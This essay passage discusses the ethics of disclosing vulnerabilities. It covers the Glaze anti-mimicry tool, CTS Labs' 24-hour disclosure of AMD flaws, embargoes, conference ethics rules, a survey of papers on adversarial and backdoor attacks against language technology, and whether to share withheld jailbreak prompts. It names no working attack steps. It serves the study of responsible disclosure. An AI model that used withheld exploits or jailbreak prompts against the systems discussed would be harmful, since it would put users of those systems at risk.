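The Glaze team's defence of imperfect protection relies on artists treating their pictures again after each update, so it challenges the assumption that Glaze is unpatchable. The team thought Carlini and his co-authors might be underestimating "artists' resilience".

Treating a picture again helps if nobody has copied it yet. An artist can replace the version on her website, and later mimics will find only the new one. This doesn't help with copies already saved. Glaze is therefore partly patchable, and how much a patch helps depends on whether mimics mostly use old collections or gather new pictures for each job.

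This gives researchers some reason to tell the makers early, as Carlini and his co-authors did, but a weaker reason to delay the paper. The makers can start work on the update as soon as they hear of the attack, whether or not the public knows, so waiting protects artists only during the weeks before the update is ready. Artists also have little reason to treat their old pictures again until they learn that the old protection has failed.

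The team's objection is stronger as a warning about how artists might react. Glaze probably still stops a careless mimic who has never heard of the attack, but an artist who reads that Glaze is useless may go back to posting untreated pictures, which anybody can imitate. Researchers can reduce this danger by saying which versions they tested and how much effort the attack takes.

### CTS Labs and AMD

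In March 2018 a small Israeli security company called CTS Labs announced that it had found 13 vulnerabilities in processors and chipsets made by or for AMD, one of the two main makers of processors for personal computers. AMD said it had received the report on 12 March, less than 24 hours before the public did. Cutress (2018), in *Security Researchers Publish Ryzen Flaws, Gave AMD 24 hours Prior Notice*, contrasted this with the usual 90 days' notice. CTS Labs had registered a website for the announcement about three weeks earlier. It had also hired a public relations firm and seemed to have briefed some journalists in advance.

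CTS Labs may also have had a financial interest. According to Notebookcheck, its website included a disclaimer that it might have "an economic interest" in the matter. Within three hours of the announcement, a short-seller called Viceroy Research published a 25-page attack on AMD and said that it had bet against the shares. CTS Labs told Motherboard that various research clients paid for its work but that Viceroy was not one of them. Viceroy also denied any financial relationship, and said that an anonymous tipster had sent it CTS Labs' report the week before, which would mean that it had the report before AMD did.

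Vice found no evidence that CTS Labs had worked with Viceroy. AMD's shares barely moved, slipping from $11.51 to $11.40.

The findings were real. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that the exploits worked on the machines its staff tested. CTS Labs had paid Trail of Bits, another security company, a reported $16,000 for this review. Check Point Research, which was not paid, reported in *Check Point Responds to AMD Flaws* (2018) that it had verified two of the vulnerabilities. But it called the way CTS Labs had published them "very irresponsible" and said CTS Labs' report might have misrepresented the danger. AMD confirmed the problems on 20 March.

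The danger was easy to exaggerate. To use the vulnerabilities, an attacker first needed administrator access to the computer, which already allows a great deal of damage. The vulnerabilities could let the attacker hide from security software and stay on the computer after the operating system was reinstalled. CTS Labs' chief executive called this "probably as bad as it gets in the world of security". Trail of Bits saw no immediate risk to most users, and thought most attackers would find it too much work to build usable tools even with full details.

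### Was the motive or the notice at fault?

CTS Labs defended the short notice with an argument that sounds a lot like Carlini's. In *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs* (Cutress, 2018), the company's finance chief estimated that a fix might take as much as a year, while everyone kept using the flawed products. He thought customers had a right to know about the flaws before they bought more.

A later repair, however, could protect most of those customers. Someone who bought an AMD processor in April could install the fix when it arrived, just like someone who had bought one in January. By contrast, an artist who posts a picture during a delay may never regain control of it. So a growing number of users is a much weaker reason to publish quickly when the vulnerability can be patched.

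CTS Labs had some reason to doubt that AMD could fix the flaws quickly. It believed that one group of flaws was partly in the hardware, where there might be no direct repair. But it admitted relying on estimates from people in the industry, and it had not given AMD time to say what was possible. *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* (Cutress, 2018) reported that AMD expected to release fixes for all the issues within weeks. CTS Labs called that timetable "drastically optimistic" and predicted months. Both companies had reasons to prefer their own estimate, but even a wait of several months would have justified negotiating a longer embargo rather than skipping it.

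The fault in CTS Labs' announcement was mainly the short notice, along with the exaggerated language, rather than its motive. If a university laboratory with no clients had made the same announcement after one day, AMD's customers would have had the same alarming news and the same lack of a repair. If CTS Labs had kept its clients and its possible interest in the shares, but had told only AMD and waited 90 days, customers would have heard about the danger and the fix together, provided AMD's estimate was right.

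Money could still explain why the notice was so short, and readers also needed to know about it to decide how sceptical to be. In its disclaimer, CTS Labs said only that it "may" have an interest, so readers couldn't tell whether it had one, which way it pointed or how large it was. The company also refused to say who had paid for the research or even what industry the client was in. It could have disclosed all of this without anybody having to judge its character.

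A reader of Schneier on Security's *Israeli Security Company Attacks AMD by Publishing Zero-Day Exploits* (2018) disputed that one day was too short, arguing that it makes no sense to give every maker advance notice regardless of the vulnerability or the effect of disclosure. Carlini would agree in general, but the argument does little to defend CTS Labs, because AMD could have used more time well.

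### Warning people without giving the method

CTS Labs did take one important precaution by withholding the technical details. Its technology chief, Ilia Luk-Zilberman, wrote in *Response to the amdflaws publication* that he thought it would be better if researchers generally told the maker and the public on the same day that a vulnerability exists and what it could do, but withheld the details until there is a fix.

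He objected that during the usual 90-day embargo, the maker decides whether to warn customers and almost never does. He also objected that if the maker misses the deadline, the researcher publishes the details anyway, so customers suffer for the maker's slowness. Both objections are reasonable. Researchers defend deadlines because deadlines put pressure on makers, but that pressure comes partly from putting customers at risk.

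His proposal suits unpatchable vulnerabilities better than the AMD case he applied it to. In the Glaze example, an immediate warning that left out the method could stop artists from relying on the program while keeping misuse at 0.1% for another 13 weeks. If the warning worked perfectly, it would prevent the 101,000 added misuses and postpone the other 26,000. A warning alone was much less useful to AMD's customers, since few could replace their processors while they waited.

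But the warning has to be believable without giving the method away. Luk-Zilberman admitted that people had doubted his company because it published no details, and said that he should have hired five outside reviewers instead of one. For Glaze, it would have been harder to keep the method secret than to make the warning believable. Some of the methods that worked against it were ordinary image-processing tools that anyone could download, so a mimic who heard that Glaze had failed might have found one in an afternoon.

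### Will the researcher keep an embargo?

A maker who receives a report wants to know whether the researcher will wait for a fix before publishing. The researcher's motive seems relevant, since someone who cares about users has a reason to protect them, while someone with a grudge may enjoy publishing early.

But most motives could lead a researcher either way. Someone who wants fame may rush to publish before a rival does, or may keep the finding secret for months to make a bigger impression at a conference. A researcher who enjoys the puzzle has no particular reason to hurry, but she may lose interest and stop answering emails. Even one who cares deeply about users may break an embargo if she comes to believe the maker is hiding the danger from them.

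A researcher's record of handling flaws is a better guide than their motives to whether they can be trusted with a new one. Carlini attacks systems for fun, yet by his account he never publicised most of the web flaws he reported, and he waited for OpenAI before publishing. Naceri, who had a grudge against Microsoft, published without waiting for fixes.

The maker's behaviour matters too, as Al Alsadi and colleagues found in their interviews. A company can probably do more to keep a report private by answering promptly and agreeing on a date than by trying to work out what kind of person sent it.

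The maker has no choice about who finds the vulnerability. If it expects the researcher to publish early, it can only work faster and prepare a warning for customers. A coordinator has more control because it decides whom else to tell. The companies affected by Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws, shared the information among themselves for several months before the public announcement in January 2018. A coordinator in that position could reasonably leave out a firm that had bet on one of the companies' shares. The coordinator can ask about such a bet without guessing whether the firm's managers are greedy.

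### How much checking a claim needs first

Editors, journalists and coordinators also must decide how much to check a claim before helping to spread it. A financial stake can justify asking for a more independent check, but how much they check should depend mostly on what will happen if the claim is wrong.

If a conference publishes a faulty attack on an experimental program that nobody uses, the researchers can correct the paper later. A false report that Glaze had failed could lead thousands of artists to give up a protection that worked. The claim about Glaze therefore needs more checking, even if the researcher making it has better motives.

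Checking an attack may not take long. CTS Labs said that Trail of Bits needed four or five days to reproduce its results from written instructions. In the faster-growing version of the Glaze example, a five-day delay would expose about 36,000 more pictures. That is a real harm, but it seems worth accepting to find out whether the attack works at all. When a check takes days and the embargo lasts months, there is little reason to check only the findings of researchers with suspicious motives.

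Trail of Bits also advised CTS Labs to disclose the vulnerabilities through a coordination centre like CERT/CC. CTS Labs accepted the firm's confirmation of the findings but ignored this advice. The researcher Kevin Beaumont told Axios (*AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism*, 2018) that the company might have valid research and still have produced "a case study how not to disclose it". Checking only whether an exploit works doesn't ensure that it is released responsibly.

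### Incentives for later researchers

Publication rewards researchers, so someone might argue that a conference should reject a sound paper by a spiteful or greedy author, even if the paper itself does no harm, because accepting it would encourage others like him.

Later researchers can't see the author's motive any better than the conference can, which is a problem for this argument. They can see whether he notified the maker and waited before publishing, and whether he got a prize. If a conference rejects authors who admit to enjoying attacks, others will learn to write about their concern for society, but they will learn to wait before publishing if it rejects authors who skipped a useful delay.

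Driving away people who like breaking things might also eventually leave fewer people who can build good defences. *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that security engineers have to think like attackers, and that they learn to do so by repeatedly looking for vulnerabilities. When someone shows Schneier a new security design, he first asks what the designer has broken, because anyone can build a system that they can't break themselves. Schneier offers this as an expert's judgement and gives no figures, and he surely exaggerates when he says that a designer who has never broken anything has no chance of producing something good. But future defenders may well keep practising because they enjoy breaking things, even if that enjoyment looks like a fault.

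The incentive argument works better against particular arrangements. If a short-seller makes a fortune by surprising a maker of heart devices, other investors will look for researchers to hire. AMD's shares fell much less than St. Jude's, so short-sellers won't always profit from such surprises. But nobody can count on them losing money, and it is better to remove the incentive than to hope that people motivated by money will stay away from security.

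Credit can work the same way. Lent and colleagues note that coordinated disclosure brings researchers prestige as well as bounties, and that some organisations publish leaderboards. An ambitious researcher can therefore gain recognition by coordinating disclosure.

### What conferences ask

The big conferences where researchers publish attacks on AI systems mostly ask about conduct and consequences. USENIX Security made a discussion of ethics compulsory in 2025 and kept the requirement in 2026. In an attack paper, that discussion would normally cover what the researchers told the makers of the affected systems and when. ICML, a machine-learning conference, asks authors for a statement on the wider impact of their work. NeurIPS, also a machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that covers its code of ethics, possible harms and safeguards for releasing risky models or data.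 It also requires accepted papers to include a declaration of funding and competing interests.

None of the three asks authors to explain their motives. That seems right, since authors could easily invent them. A reviewer can check whether a company received a report in March and ask why the authors didn't wait for a fix, but it is hard to see how she should use the fact that one author was mainly curious.

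Written rules don't guarantee that authors address these questions, and customs differ between fields. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 about attacks on language technology and defences against them. They found the papers by searching the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on computers and human language, for terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor". They read each paper for any discussion of ethics, misuse or disclosure.

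They found that 41 of the 80 papers didn't discuss ethics, and that none reported coordinated disclosure. Some researchers may have told a company privately and not mentioned it. Many were attacking older models, or ones they had trained themselves, so it wasn't always clear whom they should have told. But the papers on newer commercial models didn't report disclosure either.

Good intentions are a poor substitute for thinking about risk. Some researchers who wrote about defences were trying to protect people but didn't notice how their work might help someone else do harm. They claimed that nobody could misuse it, or presented it as morally admirable. Another team with the same aim recognised that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

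Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. For models that anyone can download, they suggest at least trying to alert the provider or the website that hosts them. They also want authors to release working code when appropriate, because defenders have less time than attackers to rebuild an attack from a description. By their count, 36% of the papers came without usable code, although researchers in this field usually justify publishing attacks as a way to raise awareness.

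### Who should get the withheld code

Researchers can choose how much of an attack to publish. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) sets out a scale that runs from the bare idea through a detailed paper, training data and trained models to source code and a finished product. Each step makes the work easier for both defenders and criminals to use. He also distinguishes the intentions of the scientists who create something from those of the people who use it. An exploit is just as dangerous in a criminal's hands whatever its creator intended, so well-meaning researchers have as much reason as anyone to be careful about what they release.

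Some authors publish their results but decide case by case who may see the riskier material. In *ADVERSA*, for example, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) withholds the prompts that succeeded against commercial language models but offers them to researchers who ask for them in order to replicate the work. An author who does this has to judge what strangers intend, because whether it is safe to send someone an exploit depends almost entirely on what that person will do with it.

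Even when deciding whether to share an exploit, the author should give more weight to the person's intentions and habits than to their motives. Suppose a bored student asks for an exploit because she wants a challenge. She plans to run it on a disconnected machine and has handled similar material safely before. A campaigner asks for the same exploit because he is worried about the public, and he intends to post it online so that everyone can see the danger. The author should send it to the student and refuse the campaigner, although his motive is more admirable.

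Motive still gives some evidence about what people will do, especially when there is little else to go on. If someone asks for an exploit against a former employer's product and spends most of the email complaining about the company, the researcher who wrote the exploit has good reason to refuse. The person may only want to check the result, but the researcher can't take the exploit back once it is shared, so wrongly sharing it could be much worse than wrongly refusing.

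It would be better to question every applicant than to send the material only to people at universities and well-known companies. The author can ask what they want to test, where they will run the code, who else will see it and when they will delete it. Selecting by affiliation is quick, and an institution can discipline someone who breaks a promise, but this approach excludes independent researchers, some of whom write attack papers themselves. Affiliation is also weak evidence of how carefully a particular professor looks after her files. An author who still has doubts after asking these questions can offer to run the attack on the applicant's own system and send back only the results.
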